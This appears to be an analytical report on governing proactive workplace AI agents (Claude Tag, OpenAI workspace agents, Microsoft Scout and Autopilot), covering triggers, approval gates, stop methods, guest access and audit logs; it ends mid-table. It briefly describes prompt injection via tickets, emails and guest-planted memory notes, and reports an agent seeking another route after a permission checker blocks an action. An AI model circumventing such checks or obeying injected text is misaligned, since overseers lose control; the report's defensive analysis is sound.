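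Claude's searches of Slack and the web are harder to restrict. Claude can search every public channel in the workspace by keyword, including those it hasn't joined. In July, nobody could narrow this search. By December, an Owner could limit it to channels Claude is in, but nobody could turn it off. Web search can't be turned off for channels either, and it runs on Anthropic's servers, outside the network filter.

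Memory also carries information between channels. Each channel has its own notes, and Claude can save general notes from public channels that it reads in every channel of the workspace. In a private channel, Claude can read the general notes but can't add to them. This keeps private information from spreading through memory, but a wrong note from one public channel can still influence what Claude does in every other channel.

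Anthropic also allows Claude to post in other public channels it belongs to when someone asks. A line under the post links to the original thread and names the person who last addressed Claude there, who may not be the person who requested the post.

The company advises starting with basic access in a few channels, reading the audit trail, and then extending access "one deliberate grant at a time".

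### Spending and records

Companies pay by usage for Claude's work in channels. They can cap spending for the organization and for each channel, but not for each person. Claude declines work that would exceed a cap. At launch, Anthropic alerted administrators when spending reached 75% and 95% of a cap.

A spending cap is a poor way to control unprompted action. Anthropic doesn't count the extra context Claude reads when deciding whether to speak, so a cap doesn't limit that reading. Unrequested work also draws on the same budget as direct requests, so if it uses up a channel's budget, Claude will decline direct requests there too.

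The records are less complete than the launch announcement suggested. In June, Anthropic promised administrators a log of everything Claude had done and who had requested each task. As of 2 December, the Activity page listed scheduled work, memory files and network events, but no administrative page showed the individual messages people sent to Claude. Other services record Claude's changes in their own logs under its service accounts, and its pull requests link to the Slack thread they came from.

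On the Enterprise plan, a company can also retrieve transcripts of Claude's sessions through the separate Compliance API. The transcripts include what Claude read as well as what it wrote. If the transcripts of channel sessions are complete, reviewers could use them to find messages that Claude chose not to answer and check whether it was right to stay silent. The Team plan has no documented way to do this. The transcripts also keep messages that people have since deleted from Slack, so they need as much protection as the channel itself.

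### Who approves a write action

Claude's channel sessions run in what Anthropic calls auto mode, in which a permission checker, rather than a person, ordinarily decides whether to allow an action. The checker runs on the model Claude Sonnet 5. If an Enterprise company turns that model off, the checker blocks actions it would otherwise allow, such as calls to outside services, unless an administrator has approved them in advance.

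Auto mode also exists in Anthropic's other products. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that it caught more dangerous commands than manual review did in the company's own tests. Those tests covered commands in a coding tool, so they don't show that the checker can recognize a reply that would embarrass a colleague without harming a computer system. When the checker blocks something in Claude Code, Claude looks for another way to do it, so a refusal doesn't necessarily end the attempt.

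Administrators can loosen the checker with allow rules, which are plain sentences that approve a type of action in advance. Anthropic permits up to 50 rules for each scope, and rules set for the organization or a workspace also apply in every channel within it. A channel can add its own rules but can't cancel the ones it inherits. A rule meant for one team's test servers could therefore apply across the company if someone mistakenly saves it at the organization level.

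The one well-documented approval gate covers personal connectors, the tools an employee has linked to their own Claude account, such as email or a calendar. Anthropic's *Personal connectors in channels* (10 September version) describes a private prompt that lets the employee allow the work, allow it but review every result before Claude posts it, or refuse. On the Enterprise plan, an Owner can make the review compulsory. At that date, only a limited number of organizations had the feature.

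However, this approval prompt never applies to unprompted actions, because Claude uses personal connectors only for requests their owner made. Work Claude starts itself runs on the channel's shared access, which has no such prompt. The rule protects employees' private accounts well, but it means that unprompted actions get less human review than requested ones.

Some work in a channel may still produce a permission request for a person to answer. Anthropic says that guests can't approve these requests and that nothing happens if a guest presses the button. It doesn't say which members can approve them or which actions trigger them. A company that wants a named person to approve deployments would need to test this step before relying on it.

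Claude usually delivers code as a draft pull request, which a person can review before merging, but Slack posts have no comparable checkpoint. In July, Anthropic's *Customize Claude Tag* suggested that members could tell Claude to "ask before posting anything longer than a screen". Claude saves this to memory as a standing instruction, but the software has no approval gate to hold the message back.

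### Routines, and instructions that accumulate

Claude can run scheduled and event-driven jobs, which Anthropic calls routines. Any channel member can create one by asking, and it runs with the channel's access. Some of Anthropic's examples come close to discretionary triggers. In one, Claude checks a dashboard of alerts on a schedule and posts a first diagnosis of anything new before anyone asks. In another, it collects requests from a channel, including those in posts that don't tag it.

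Routines have their own triggers, so turning off "Respond automatically" doesn't stop them. A team that turns it off may still find Claude responding to untagged posts in a batch every morning. Members can see the routines on the Routines tab of the Configure page. Schedules use UTC unless someone names another time zone, so routines can run at times the team doesn't expect.

On one team at Anthropic, an unprompted action by Claude led to a standing instruction. *How Anthropic employees use Claude Tag* (Todorova, 2026) describes a channel where Claude reviews marketing material before the lawyers do. Claude flagged three points in a newsletter and, minutes later, resolved one of them unprompted using internal documents. Molly Villagra, a lawyer on the team, told it to try to verify such points itself in future, and Claude added that to its instructions. Villagra then created a routine in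 which Claude reviews the lawyers' feedback every Friday and proposes changes to the instructions for her approval.

According to Todorova, the channel cut review time from a day or more to 30 minutes. The account is promotional and gives no count of the problems Claude missed, so we can't tell whether the faster reviews were as good. But the weekly approval is sensible, because the instructions keep growing and someone has to notice when they are wrong.

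### Six ways of stopping it

As of 4 December, Anthropic listed six ways to stop Claude from responding, which it ordered from quietest to most complete.

| Method | Who can use it | Kind of limit | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask it to stay quiet in a thread | Any channel member | Standing instruction | Its activity everywhere else |
| Remove it from the channel | Any member, unless a Slack administrator restricts the command | Enforced control | Notes and routines, which return if someone adds Claude back |
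| Turn off the switch for a channel, a workspace or all channels | An Owner or Claude Tag admin | Enforced control | All data, and private conversations with members who have connected an account |
| Remove the channel's scope | Normally an Owner | Enforced deletion, but not always a stop | Possibly Claude itself, with access inherited from the workspace |
| Delete a bundle | An Owner or Claude Tag admin; sometimes only an Owner | Enforced loss of access | Claude, its notes and its routines |
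| Uninstall the app | Whoever manages the workspace's Slack apps | Enforced control | Bundles, which belong to the organization |

The list's order is misleading for someone who needs Claude to stop posting, because the switch, listed third, does this more reliably than the fourth or fifth method. The fourth deletes the channel's sessions, notes and routines, but Claude may keep answering there. Anthropic advises removing Claude from the channel first. The fifth revokes credentials but still lets Claude post, and sessions already running may keep a revoked credential for a short time. The switch also stays in effect if a member invites Claude back, while removal from the channel does not.

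The fourth method and the last have become more destructive since July, when neither deleted any data. By December, uninstalling the app also deleted the workspace's Claude data, including notes, routines and transcripts. An administrator who learned in July that uninstalling was a harmless way to pause the agent could now lose months of its notes.

Anthropic warns that in channels shared between linked workspaces, routines and threads Claude has already joined can keep running after an administrator turns off the organization's switch. It doesn't say whether this also happens in ordinary channels, so it is safer to disable the routines separately.

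The list leaves out several useful controls, including "Respond automatically", the Stop button and thumbs-down. Pressing Stop under a thread ends the current work, keeps the session, and posts the name of whoever pressed it. Selecting thumbs-down under one of Claude's replies mutes the whole thread until someone mentions Claude there or unmutes it.

The effect of asking Claude to respond only when mentioned depends on where someone posts the request. In a thread, Claude is expected to follow an instruction like "only respond when I @-mention you." In July, a similar request about the whole channel only added a line to Claude's memory. By 22 November, Anthropic had changed this so that when a member posts the request at the top level of the channel, Claude switches the channel to "Only when @-mentioned" and confirms the change. If no confirmation appears, the member has to change the setting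 on the Configure page.

### When a contractor joins the channel

Suppose Priya asks in a channel which release introduced a limit on payment retries. She doesn't tag Claude, but it finds the answer in a code repository that the channel inherits from the workspace and replies in a thread. The next day Lena, a contractor with a Slack guest account, joins the channel. A setting determines what Claude does next. In July that setting had two values, allow and restrict, and as of 4 December it had three.

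| | Restrict (default) | Channel only | Full access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can choose it | An Owner or Claude Tag admin | An Owner or Claude Tag admin | Only an Owner |
| Does Claude announce the change when Lena joins? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can Priya get another unprompted reply? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can Claude still use the inherited repository? | No, because it doesn't answer | No | Yes |
| Can Claude search the workspace? | No | No | No |

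Under Restrict, Claude posts a short notice and then stays out of the conversation. If Priya mentions Claude, it refuses and explains the guest rule. When the last guest leaves, Claude announces that it is back to normal.

Under Channel only, Priya's next message in the thread starts the conversation again with less access. Claude loses the repository because it came from the workspace, but would keep one that an administrator had attached directly to the channel. "Respond automatically" stays on, so Claude may still answer Priya's untagged questions. Lena can start a conversation by mentioning Claude or join one of its threads, and can ask it to use its remaining tools. She can't stop, mute or restart it, so if Claude posts something wrong while only she is online, she has to wait for a member to stop it.

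Under Full access, Claude carries on as before, except that it can't search the workspace or read other channels while Lena is there. It can still answer Priya's next untagged question from the repository, even though Lena may have no right to see the code. Claude doesn't post a notice that the audience has changed. According to Anthropic, Full access also makes Claude skip its check for guests in every channel the setting covers. An Owner who chooses it for the whole workspace to help one project therefore removes the check in every channel that doesn't have its own value.

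None of the three settings removes the reply that Claude posted before Lena arrived, and she can read that reply if Slack shows her the channel's history. Claude can delete its own posts on request, but only those from the conversation's current session. Under Restrict, Claude no longer answers requests, and under Channel only, the conversation has started over, so either way it is probably too late to ask Claude to delete the reply.

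The channel's notes are a longer-lasting problem. Under Channel only, Claude can change them at Lena's request. Once she leaves, Claude has full access again in new conversations, where it reads the same notes. A mistaken or malicious line she had it add could then influence Claude when it has far more access than she did, so a member should check the notes when a guest leaves.

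## OpenAI workspace agents: triggers chosen by the person who builds the agent

OpenAI lets employees build their own agents and decide what starts them, whereas Anthropic offers a single agent, Claude Tag, and lets the people in a channel adjust when it speaks. OpenAI introduced its workspace agents on 22 April in *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) as shared agents for work that a team does repeatedly, such as reviewing software requests or compiling weekly figures. They run on OpenAI's servers, so they keep working when nobody is logged in. OpenAI's product team built one that answers employees' questions in Slack channels, links to the relevant documentation and can file a ticket when it finds a new issue.

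A builder describes the job in plain language or starts from a template, then chooses the agent's instructions, files and apps. The builder owns the agent and can invite colleagues to edit it.

### What starts a run

Suppose Priya builds an agent to help with her company's software releases. As of 22 November 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, it could start work in four ways:

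- Devon opens it in ChatGPT, or mentions its handle in Slack, and asks it something.
- A schedule starts it every Monday, and it posts the week's releases in a Slack channel.
- Another program starts it through an API, an interface that lets programs send each other requests. A support system could do this whenever a customer reports an urgent fault.
- Someone posts an ordinary message in a Slack channel that Priya has connected to it.

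When a program starts the run, it passes text to the agent. The program receives a link to the conversation but not the agent's answer, according to OpenAI's *Trigger workspace agent runs*. If the text passed to the agent comes from a support ticket, an outsider could use it for prompt injection.

In Slack, Priya chooses the channel and whether the agent replies automatically or only when mentioned. Colleagues with editing rights can rewrite the agent's instructions and publish a new version, but only the owner can change the channel setup. Claude Tag's users can quieten the agent in a channel, but OpenAI documents no similar switch. If the agent becomes a nuisance, people in the channel have to ask Priya or remove OpenAI's Slack app from the channel, which would presumably silence every workspace agent there.

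They may not have agreed to the agent. OpenAI's main help page tells builders to add the Slack app to a channel before connecting an agent. But as of June 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agents App in Slack* required this step only for private channels. If that is right, a builder can connect an agent to a public channel where nobody has added the app.

The mention-only setting also allows some unprompted replies. Once someone has mentioned the agent in a thread, it may answer later messages there that it identifies as relevant. OpenAI added this feature on 28 May, according to its *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026), and builders can turn it on or off.

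### "Every message" or "all relevant messages"

OpenAI's main help page describes the automatic setting as one in which the agent "responds to every message in the channel", while its page about the Slack app lists the option on the builder's screen as "Respond to all relevant messages".

The second description, which uses the word "relevant", is probably right because it quotes the label that builders see. OpenAI also uses "relevant" for replies in threads. A product change doesn't explain the difference, because OpenAI was already using "every message" in June, the month of the other page. Both descriptions could be partly true if the agent reads every message but replies only to the relevant ones.

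An agent that answers every message is triggered by a defined event. It is tiresome but predictable, and it suits a channel where every post is a request. An agent that answers only relevant messages has a discretionary trigger and is harder to predict. In the earlier example of a channel where 20 of 1,000 messages call for action, the first agent would post 980 unwanted replies. The second would post fewer, but the number depends on how well it judges relevance, and OpenAI has not published its method for judging relevance or an error rate.

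In Dust, another company's agent platform, an agent replies to every message when "Respond to all messages in channel" is turned on, even if its instructions tell it to answer only relevant ones. A builder who assumes OpenAI's setting works the same way could connect an agent to a help channel and be puzzled when it ignores some questions.

Builders can also write instructions for each channel, for example that the agent should answer questions about release dates and ignore bug reports. These standing instructions may improve the agent's judgment but can't guarantee that it will stay silent. Builders can easily check how a particular agent behaves by connecting it to a test channel and posting a few messages unrelated to its job.

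### Approvals and action constraints

Write actions in connected apps default to "Always ask", so the agent needs approval before it sends, edits, posts or deletes anything through them. Depending on the app, the builder can change this to "Never ask" or use a custom setting with different rules for different actions. For example, Priya could let her agent update a release calendar without asking but require approval before it sends an email.

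OpenAI doesn't say whether an agent's reply in a Slack channel counts as a write action. The reply probably doesn't count, because automatic replies would be of little use if someone had to approve each one. If it doesn't, an agent with every app set to "Always ask" can still post something wrong or confidential in the channel without approval.

Builders can also add action constraints, which limit what an agent may ask an app to do. For example, a constraint can allow email only to addresses at one domain, or let the agent read only one Google document. The builder describes the limit in ordinary language, OpenAI's software turns it into a rule, and the builder reviews the rule before saving it. The review matters because the software enforces the generated rule even if it doesn't match what the builder meant. Constraints work only with supported apps.

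OpenAI notes that a constraint governs the agent's request to an app but doesn't filter the data the app returns. In the company's example, a builder stops an agent from searching email for the word "confidential". The agent can still search for something else, such as a customer's name, and receive an email that contains "confidential".

Builders therefore get more protection from listing what an agent may do than from listing what it may not. If an agent may open only the release notes, it can't retrieve a salary spreadsheet through that app, whatever it searches for. An agent restricted only by a list of banned search terms can still access the rest of the mailbox.

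A limit on email recipients stops the agent from emailing a price list to a supplier, but not from reading instructions injected into that supplier's emails or posting the list in Slack.

### A personal mailbox in a shared channel

An agent can log in to an app in two ways. With an end-user account, each person who runs the agent uses their own login. With an agent-owned account, everyone shares one login, which may belong to a service account or to an employee.

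In Slack, only the shared login works. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) explains that Slack can't pause a run while each person who calls on the agent logs in. A builder must therefore switch all of an existing agent's apps to shared connections before adding it to a channel.

Suppose Priya connects her own work email because the release announcements arrive there. Devon asks in the channel whether a customer has complained about the latest release. The agent searches Priya's mailbox with her access and posts what it finds, where everyone in the channel can read it. Lena, the contractor, then asks the agent to tell the customer that a fix will arrive on Friday, and it emails the customer from Priya's address. If Priya chose "Never ask" for email, nobody has to approve the message. If the agent also replies automatically, it might search her mailbox without being asked,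 after Devon merely writes in the channel that he wonders whether the customer is unhappy.

OpenAI warns that "Other people may be able to trigger actions through that connection". It advises builders to use a service account where possible and to give it only the access the agent needs. If they use a personal account anyway, it recommends limiting what the connection can do and keeping the agent in a trusted channel with only company employees.

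A service account solves part of the problem. Its mailbox contains only what the company sends there, and emails no longer go out in Priya's name. But, as with Claude Tag's service accounts, everyone in the channel benefits from the same access, so the builder has to limit it to what is appropriate for the person with the fewest rights.

Limits that a company sets in ChatGPT may not apply in Slack. OpenAI says its role-based access controls let people in ChatGPT see and run only the agents they have permission to use. But on Slack's Enterprise Grid, it says, users can invoke any agent added to one of their Slack workspaces. An agent that Priya keeps private in ChatGPT may therefore be open to everyone in the Slack channel.

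Memory is better separated. According to OpenAI's security overview, which describes the product as of 29 April, an agent keeps a separate memory for each person who uses it in ChatGPT and for each Slack channel. It doesn't combine them, so what Priya tells the agent privately shouldn't reach the channel through its memory.

### Who answers an approval request

OpenAI doesn't document who receives the approval request when a Slack message or a schedule starts the run, or how long the request stays open.

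OpenAI is clearer about scheduled tasks, a separate ChatGPT feature that people use to automate their own work. According to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* (as of 29 November), a task that needs approval pauses until its user reviews the request. Approval is simple in this case because the task belongs to one person and uses that person's accounts, whereas a workspace agent in a channel may serve dozens of people through an account that none of them owns.

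OpenAI's *Trigger a Workspace Agent from the API* (2026) includes the approval setting in its list of what to check when OpenAI's server has accepted an API run but the agent has written nothing. It tells builders to make sure an action is auto-approved if they want it to happen automatically. OpenAI has since added a "suspended" status for runs waiting for "an external action or tool". This may include waiting for approval, but OpenAI doesn't say who could give it.

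A scheduled run that reaches an approval gate when nobody is there to approve it therefore probably waits or ends without doing anything. That is safe, but it gives the builder a reason to choose "Never ask". OpenAI advises auto-approving only low-risk write actions and keeping the gate for sensitive ones until the builder has reviewed the workflow with the person responsible for that part of the business.

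When a run starts in a channel, the protection the gate gives depends on who can approve. If the person who made the request can approve, Lena could approve the email from Priya's account. The gate would then catch the agent's mistakes but wouldn't protect Priya from Lena. If only Priya can approve, her account is safer, but the work stops when she is on holiday. And if the agent acts on a remark that nobody addressed to it, there is no requester to ask for approval.

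A company can find out who receives the approval request by connecting an agent to an unimportant document, leaving it on "Always ask" and having a colleague ask for an edit from Slack. It should repeat the test with an untagged message and with a schedule, noting who receives the approval request each time. Until it has done so, it shouldn't rely on "Always ask" to protect a personal account in a shared channel.

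### What administrators control

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Whether employees can use workspace agents | Administrator |
| Who may run, build and publish agents | Administrator, by role |
| Which apps and app actions are available | Administrator |
| Which of those apps an agent uses, and when it needs approval | Builder |
| Which Slack channel it works in, and whether it replies automatically | Owner |
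| What its instructions are | Owner or any editor |

At launch, agents were off by default on the Enterprise plan but on by default on the Business plan, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business release notes* (2026). A company on the Business plan may therefore have had access to agents before anyone there decided to allow them.

Administrators can grant separate permissions for running agents, building them, publishing them in the company directory, and publishing agents that use agent-owned connections. OpenAI advises granting that last permission only to people who understand that others may act through the builder's account. It doesn't say whether withholding the permission also stops someone from connecting an unpublished agent to Slack. A separate permission controls which roles can use the Slack integration, and withholding that one is the more direct way to keep agents out of channels.

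Administrators have no documented setting that makes every agent in Slack respond only when mentioned. In OpenAI's *Deploy ChatGPT workspace agents to Slack*, they make Slack available, and each agent's channel and reply behaviour are configured later. They must also let all Slack users manage user groups, because each agent's handle is a user group.

Administrators have more control over actions. Where an app supports it, they can allow read actions while blocking write actions, and they can set constraints across the workspace. These controls are enforced, so they don't depend on each builder choosing carefully. An administrator who wants no agent to email outsiders should use these controls to set that limit.

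Even with workspace agents turned off, ChatGPT may still act unprompted in Slack. Since 25 August, employees on the Enterprise plan have been able to create personal tasks that start when someone posts in a chosen Slack channel. These tasks have their own permission, which is off by default.

OpenAI gives administrators a list of their company's agents, showing each one's recent activity, connected apps, memory files and schedules. Administrators can suspend or delete an agent. As of 29 April, they could limit spending for the workspace or by role, but not for a single agent, although OpenAI noted that agents may use more credits in busy Slack channels.

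Enterprise customers can also export logs, usually within 30 minutes of an event. The logs cover runs, messages the agent wrote, requests to apps, and changes to triggers and memory. A separate interface provides each agent's full configuration and a trace of every run. OpenAI's list of logged events doesn't include who approved an action or which channel messages an agent read and left unanswered. The run traces may include approvals, but an ignored message that never starts a run has no trace.

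## Microsoft Scout and Autopilot: agents with their own directory identity

Microsoft plans to give each agent its own account in Microsoft Entra, the company directory service that records who may sign in and what each account can open. Each agent would then have a name, permissions and an activity record separate from any employee's. An OpenAI workspace agent in Slack instead acts through a login that everyone in the channel shares.

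On 2 June 2026, Microsoft announced Scout, the first of what it calls "Autopilots", always-on agents that work autonomously, "with their own identity", on a person's behalf. Scout is built on the open-source agent software OpenClaw and serves one employee across Outlook, the employee's files and Teams, Microsoft's program for chat and meetings. Without being asked at the time, it can prepare material for a meeting, block out calendar time before a deadline or point out that a decision has stalled. Law (2026) reported in *Microsoft Scout and the Agentic Upgrade Coming to Teams and M365* that Scout also joins group chats and handles email threads, so one employee's agent can write to colleagues who never chose to have it.

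### From Scout to Autopilot

In September, Microsoft used the category's name, Autopilot, for a product. *‘A new OS for work’: Microsoft’s Copilot super app adds Autopilot* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 25 September that Microsoft's new Copilot app would include Autopilot, an always-on agent billed by usage. *Home, Code, Autopilot Mark Major Microsoft Copilot Overhaul* (Millward, 2026) reported that a private preview was due at the end of that month. On 17 November, the first day of Microsoft's Ignite conference, *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* (Spataro, 2026) announced that Autopilot was starting to reach customers in Frontier, the company's early-access programme.

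Microsoft promises similar help from Scout and Autopilot, but they run in different places. The Scout preview was a program on the employee's own computer. Autopilot runs on dedicated computing power in Microsoft's cloud, so it keeps working after the employee switches off the laptop. Microsoft's *Introducing Autopilot, your personal and proactive agent* (2026) doesn't mention Scout, so it is unclear whether Autopilot replaces it. Administrators can let Autopilot work on company-managed devices as well as in the cloud, which may mean Microsoft is moving Scout's desktop abilities into the newer product.

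To set up an Autopilot, Priya would name it and choose a goal, such as keeping a release on schedule. The agent then maps her commitments, her collaborators and the way she works, and proposes a plan. Once she approves the plan, the agent watches her channels for updates, decides for itself which messages call for action, and follows up on conversations.

*Copilot Autopilot is coming…* (Quickenden, 2026) describes a demonstration at Ignite in which an Autopilot called Sebastian drafted 40 replies to Teams messages and queued them for its owner to edit. An agent that only drafts can't send an embarrassing message by itself, but checking 40 drafts at half a minute each takes 20 minutes, and an owner in a hurry may approve some unread.

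Most of the controls around the agent are as new as the agent itself, and they belong largely to Agent 365, Microsoft's system for registering and supervising agents. Office Watch's *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026) reports that 76 of the 215 features Microsoft presented at Ignite were generally available, and that most of the features for governing agents were still in preview.

| Product or feature | Status | As of |
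|---|---|---|
| Agent 365 | Generally available since May | 17 November 2026 |
| Separate admin page for the agents built into Teams | Generally available | July 2026 |
| Scout | Experimental release for Frontier customers | June 2026 |
| Autopilot | Rolling out to Frontier customers | 17 November 2026 |
| Directory identities for other companies' agents | Preview, with rollout due to finish in December | 17 November 2026 |
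| Shared view of the risk each agent poses | Preview | 17 November 2026 |
| Agent 365 "action center" | Private preview planned for December | 18 November 2026 |

Frontier products come with no service guarantees, and Microsoft doesn't intend them for production use, according to a notice reproduced in itelio's *Microsoft Agent 365 becomes generally available (GA)*. A team that adds Autopilot to its everyday channels is therefore testing it on colleagues.

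### How an agent with its own identity acts

Suppose Priya's Autopilot notices that a supplier hasn't confirmed a delivery date and decides to send a reminder. With a directory identity, the action goes through these stages:

1. **Authorization.** An administrator has allowed Priya to have an Autopilot. The agent has its own directory entry, and the company has decided which permissions go with it.
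2. **Sign-in.** The agent uses credentials tied to that entry, which Microsoft says it limits to the task at hand and keeps out of logs. Company rules can refuse the sign-in, for example because the agent has started to look risky.
3. **Action.** Outlook checks whether this identity may send the email. A data-protection policy can also check the content before it leaves.
4. **Record.** The log attributes the email to the agent.
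5. **Withdrawal.** If the reminder was a mistake, an administrator can revoke the agent's access and leave Priya's alone.

The record is less informative for unprompted actions than for requested ones. According to Microsoft's November update on Agent 365 (2026), administrators can see what someone asked an agent, what it did, which tools it called and whether it succeeded, if the platform supplies this information. Nobody asked for the reminder, so a reviewer would have to reconstruct the reason for it from Priya's goal and whatever the agent had been reading.

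The permissions in the first stage can also be broader than anyone intended. According to Microsoft's guide to Teams policies, an agent created from an Agent 365 template (a "blueprint") receives the policies that the company gives new employees by default. If new employees can start chats with people outside the company, so can the agent. Other policies decide whether it can invite guests, join another organization's meetings, start group chats or delete messages it has sent. Microsoft advises administrators to review these settings, which they can change for each agent. They should do this before the agent's first run, because defaults that suit a new employee may be far too permissive for software that writes to people unprompted.

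### Whose authority an action carries

The name in a log shows who acted, but not whose permission allowed the action. An agent can sign in under its own name and still depend on access that an employee delegated to it.

| Arrangement | Name in the log | What the agent can reach | Who can answer for a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent signs in as Priya | Priya | Whatever Priya can reach | Priya appears to have done it, even if she never saw it |
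| The agent has its own identity and uses Priya's authority | The agent, ideally with a note that it acted for Priya | The part of Priya's access that she or the company passed on | Priya for the goal she set; the administrator for the limits |
| The agent has its own identity and its own permissions | The agent | Whatever an administrator granted | The agent's registered owner and whoever granted the access |

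Microsoft described the middle arrangement when it launched Scout. It promised that whenever Scout acted for someone, a company would know "precisely whose authority it carried", and that each agent would have its own Entra identity instead of an anonymous shared account.

In the preview, however, Scout used the employee's existing Microsoft 365 credentials and had the same permissions as that employee, according to Microsoft's responsible-AI FAQ from June. One notice to administrators, reproduced in itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, introduces Autopilots as agents with their own identity, but then adds that the Scout app "uses the user's identity to operate". Most likely, Microsoft was announcing the category it wanted to build while shipping an earlier desktop program that its own staff had been using.

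If Scout instead sent the reminder from Priya's account, the company's email records would presumably show Priya as the sender. A security team that blocked the account to stop Scout would also lock her out.

Autopilot is closer to the launch description, since Microsoft states that each Autopilot has its own identity in Agent 365. But one of Microsoft's sample tasks is building an expense report from receipts in the owner's inbox, which requires some access to the owner's mail. Microsoft's introduction doesn't explain how the agent gets this access, or whether an email it sends carries its own name or its owner's. A company in the preview can find out by having an Autopilot email a test account, then checking the sender and the audit log.

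### Enrolment and device policy

Microsoft left Scout off by default, and its guide for administrators listed two requirements for enabling Scout. First, an administrator had to turn on Frontier, either for everyone or for named users. The second requirement combined a policy on each employee's device, a signed statement from the administrator accepting that data could leave Microsoft 365, and a licence for GitHub Copilot, the coding assistant whose service ran Scout's language models.

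Anyone could install the program, but sign-in failed until both gates were open, and the program gave no clear reason for the failure. The device policy, which administrators set through Microsoft's management tool Intune, was also closed by default. If an administrator disabled the setting or never configured it, employees could see a waitlist screen instead of a sign-in, according to Microsoft's set-up instructions. (The setting's name, "Allow Clawpilot Frontier access", still contained the product's internal name.)

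These enforced controls determine who can have Scout. They don't limit what Scout does for those people or require anyone to consult the colleagues whose chats and emails it reads.

### Who decides what is sensitive

At launch, Microsoft wrote that sensitive actions "can require a human to sign off", which leaves open whether they normally do. The June FAQ indicates that sign-off was the default in ordinary conversations with Scout. Scout paused before a sensitive action and showed the employee an approval prompt, often with a preview of the email or the exact command. Microsoft's examples of sensitive actions were sending an email, posting in Teams, running a command that writes to the disk or uses the network, and changing a file that no existing approval covered.

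Microsoft chose the initial list, and it has gaps. Microsoft's user guide gives "Decline the 4 PM meeting" as a sample request. Declining a meeting also sends something to colleagues, but neither document makes clear whether it needs approval.

The employee could then change the list. At each prompt, Priya could approve the action once, deny it or choose "Always allow", which added the pattern to a list of actions that no longer needed approval. For a command, the pattern was text with wildcards. For an email, Microsoft didn't explain whether "Always allow" covered one recipient or every email Scout might send.

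One example pattern in the user guide, `python *.py`, lets Scout run any Python script without asking. A script can delete files or send data over the network, so approving this pattern could let Scout take many actions that would otherwise need approval.

Priya could also mark folders that Scout must always ask about and block whole kinds of command. She could switch off any of four categories of tool: file access, commands, web browsing, and complex searches across Microsoft 365. Switching off a category is an enforced control, because the model no longer has those tools. But none of the four covers the tools that send email or post in Teams, which matter most for an agent that acts unprompted. The guide also doesn't describe any list of approved recipients or websites, although Microsoft promised at launch that agents could reach only "the resources and destinations you've approved".

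Microsoft offered optional modes in which Scout didn't ask for approval at each step, but recommended them only for low-risk work. According to the same FAQ, Scout never carries out a sensitive action without explicit consent, which can be true only if turning on such a mode counts as consent to everything that follows. A company that wanted to require approval, rather than leave the choice to each employee, would first have needed its administrators to disable or restrict these modes for the whole organization.

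### When nobody is there to approve

Scout had two ways to run without a message from its user. One was heartbeat mode, in which it ran a prompt the employee had written, such as an instruction to sort the inbox, at intervals of 15 minutes to two hours. At the shortest interval, it would run about 36 times in a nine-hour working day. On each run, Scout judged what needed doing.

The second way was an automation, which ran at a set time or when a condition became true. Employees wrote these conditions in plain language. A condition such as "the build has failed" is a defined event, but if Priya wrote "a supplier seems likely to miss a deadline", Scout would have to judge for itself when to start.

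According to Microsoft's documentation, Scout skipped any action that needed approval during a heartbeat run. OpenAI does not specify what its workspace agents do in this situation. Skipping the action is the safer choice, but the employee may not find out about it. Microsoft says the heartbeat log shows what Scout did and when, so the log may leave out what Scout skipped.

A second heartbeat rule limited outgoing emails and Teams messages to "generic content" and barred private data. Sending a message normally needs approval, so the first rule should already have stopped heartbeat from sending any. The second rule presumably applied when the employee had loosened heartbeat's permissions, which the settings allowed. It looks weaker than the first, since deciding whether a sentence is generic takes judgment, probably the model's own.

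According to Microsoft's general FAQ, Scout tagged emails, web pages and Teams messages as untrusted and treated them as data. This is the usual defence against prompt injection, but a forged email can still pass for a genuine task.

### Sensitivity labels

Purview, Microsoft's data-protection service, can stop people from sharing documents and emails that their company has labeled with terms such as "Confidential". When it launched Scout, Microsoft wrote that Scout would enforce such policies "before anything is sent or written".

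In the preview, the check applied to a whole session. If Scout read an email labelled "Confidential", the session took on that level. Scout then wouldn't write the labelled content to unprotected places, including Teams channels, plain text files and outside tools. If the employee asked it to share classified material, Scout reminded them of the session's level and asked for confirmation. Microsoft doesn't say whether confirming would override the restriction on channels.

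The June FAQ lists limits that the launch post left out. GitHub Copilot processed Scout's exchanges with the language model under separate terms, and could pass those exchanges to other companies. Label enforcement, retention rules and legal searches of company records didn't apply to that processing. The check before sending could keep a confidential email out of a channel, but the email's text might already have left Microsoft 365 for the model to read. The administrator's signed statement concerned this data flow.

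Text that Scout wrote also didn't always inherit a label. Scout could summarize a confidential email in a new, unlabeled document, which an employee might later share freely. Labels also don't protect files that people forget to label. In Google's trial, the unfinished poster that Team Agent linked to would have passed this kind of check unless someone had already labeled it as a private draft.

### What administrators can set for Autopilot

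When Microsoft launched Scout, Law reported that full controls for company administrators were still in development. By 20 November, Autopilot had its own page in Microsoft's admin center. Administrators could decide who had access, whether agents worked only in the cloud or also on managed devices, and whether agents' actions were approved automatically.

Auto-approval is the most important of the three, but Microsoft's introduction doesn't state its default or which actions it covers. In Microsoft's demonstration, Autopilot filled in an expense form and checked with its owner before submitting it. It isn't clear whether Autopilot would still check with auto-approval on. An administrator should look at this setting before giving any employee access.

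The same page shows how many people use Autopilot, how much it costs, and which tools, models and groups are most active. A busy agent will score well on all of these measures even if colleagues find most of its messages a nuisance. Autopilot requires usage-based billing, and Quickenden notes that the $30 Microsoft 365 Copilot licence doesn't cover it.

### The agents built into Teams

Microsoft also builds agents into Teams itself, including Channel Agent, which works in channels, and Facilitator, which takes notes in meetings. Neither is a personal agent like Scout. According to Microsoft's round-up of new Teams features (2026), as of 4 December Facilitator could also take notes from a phone or in Teams Rooms, Microsoft's equipment for meeting rooms. Once Facilitator is running in a meeting, it takes notes without being asked for each one, so these are unprompted actions of a predictable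 kind.

Until July 2026, a company could block these agents with the general switch for Microsoft's own Teams apps. That month, Microsoft moved them, along with Copilot Agent, to a separate page where administrators can allow or block each agent, assign it to particular people and adjust its settings. The general switch no longer applied to them.

| Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|
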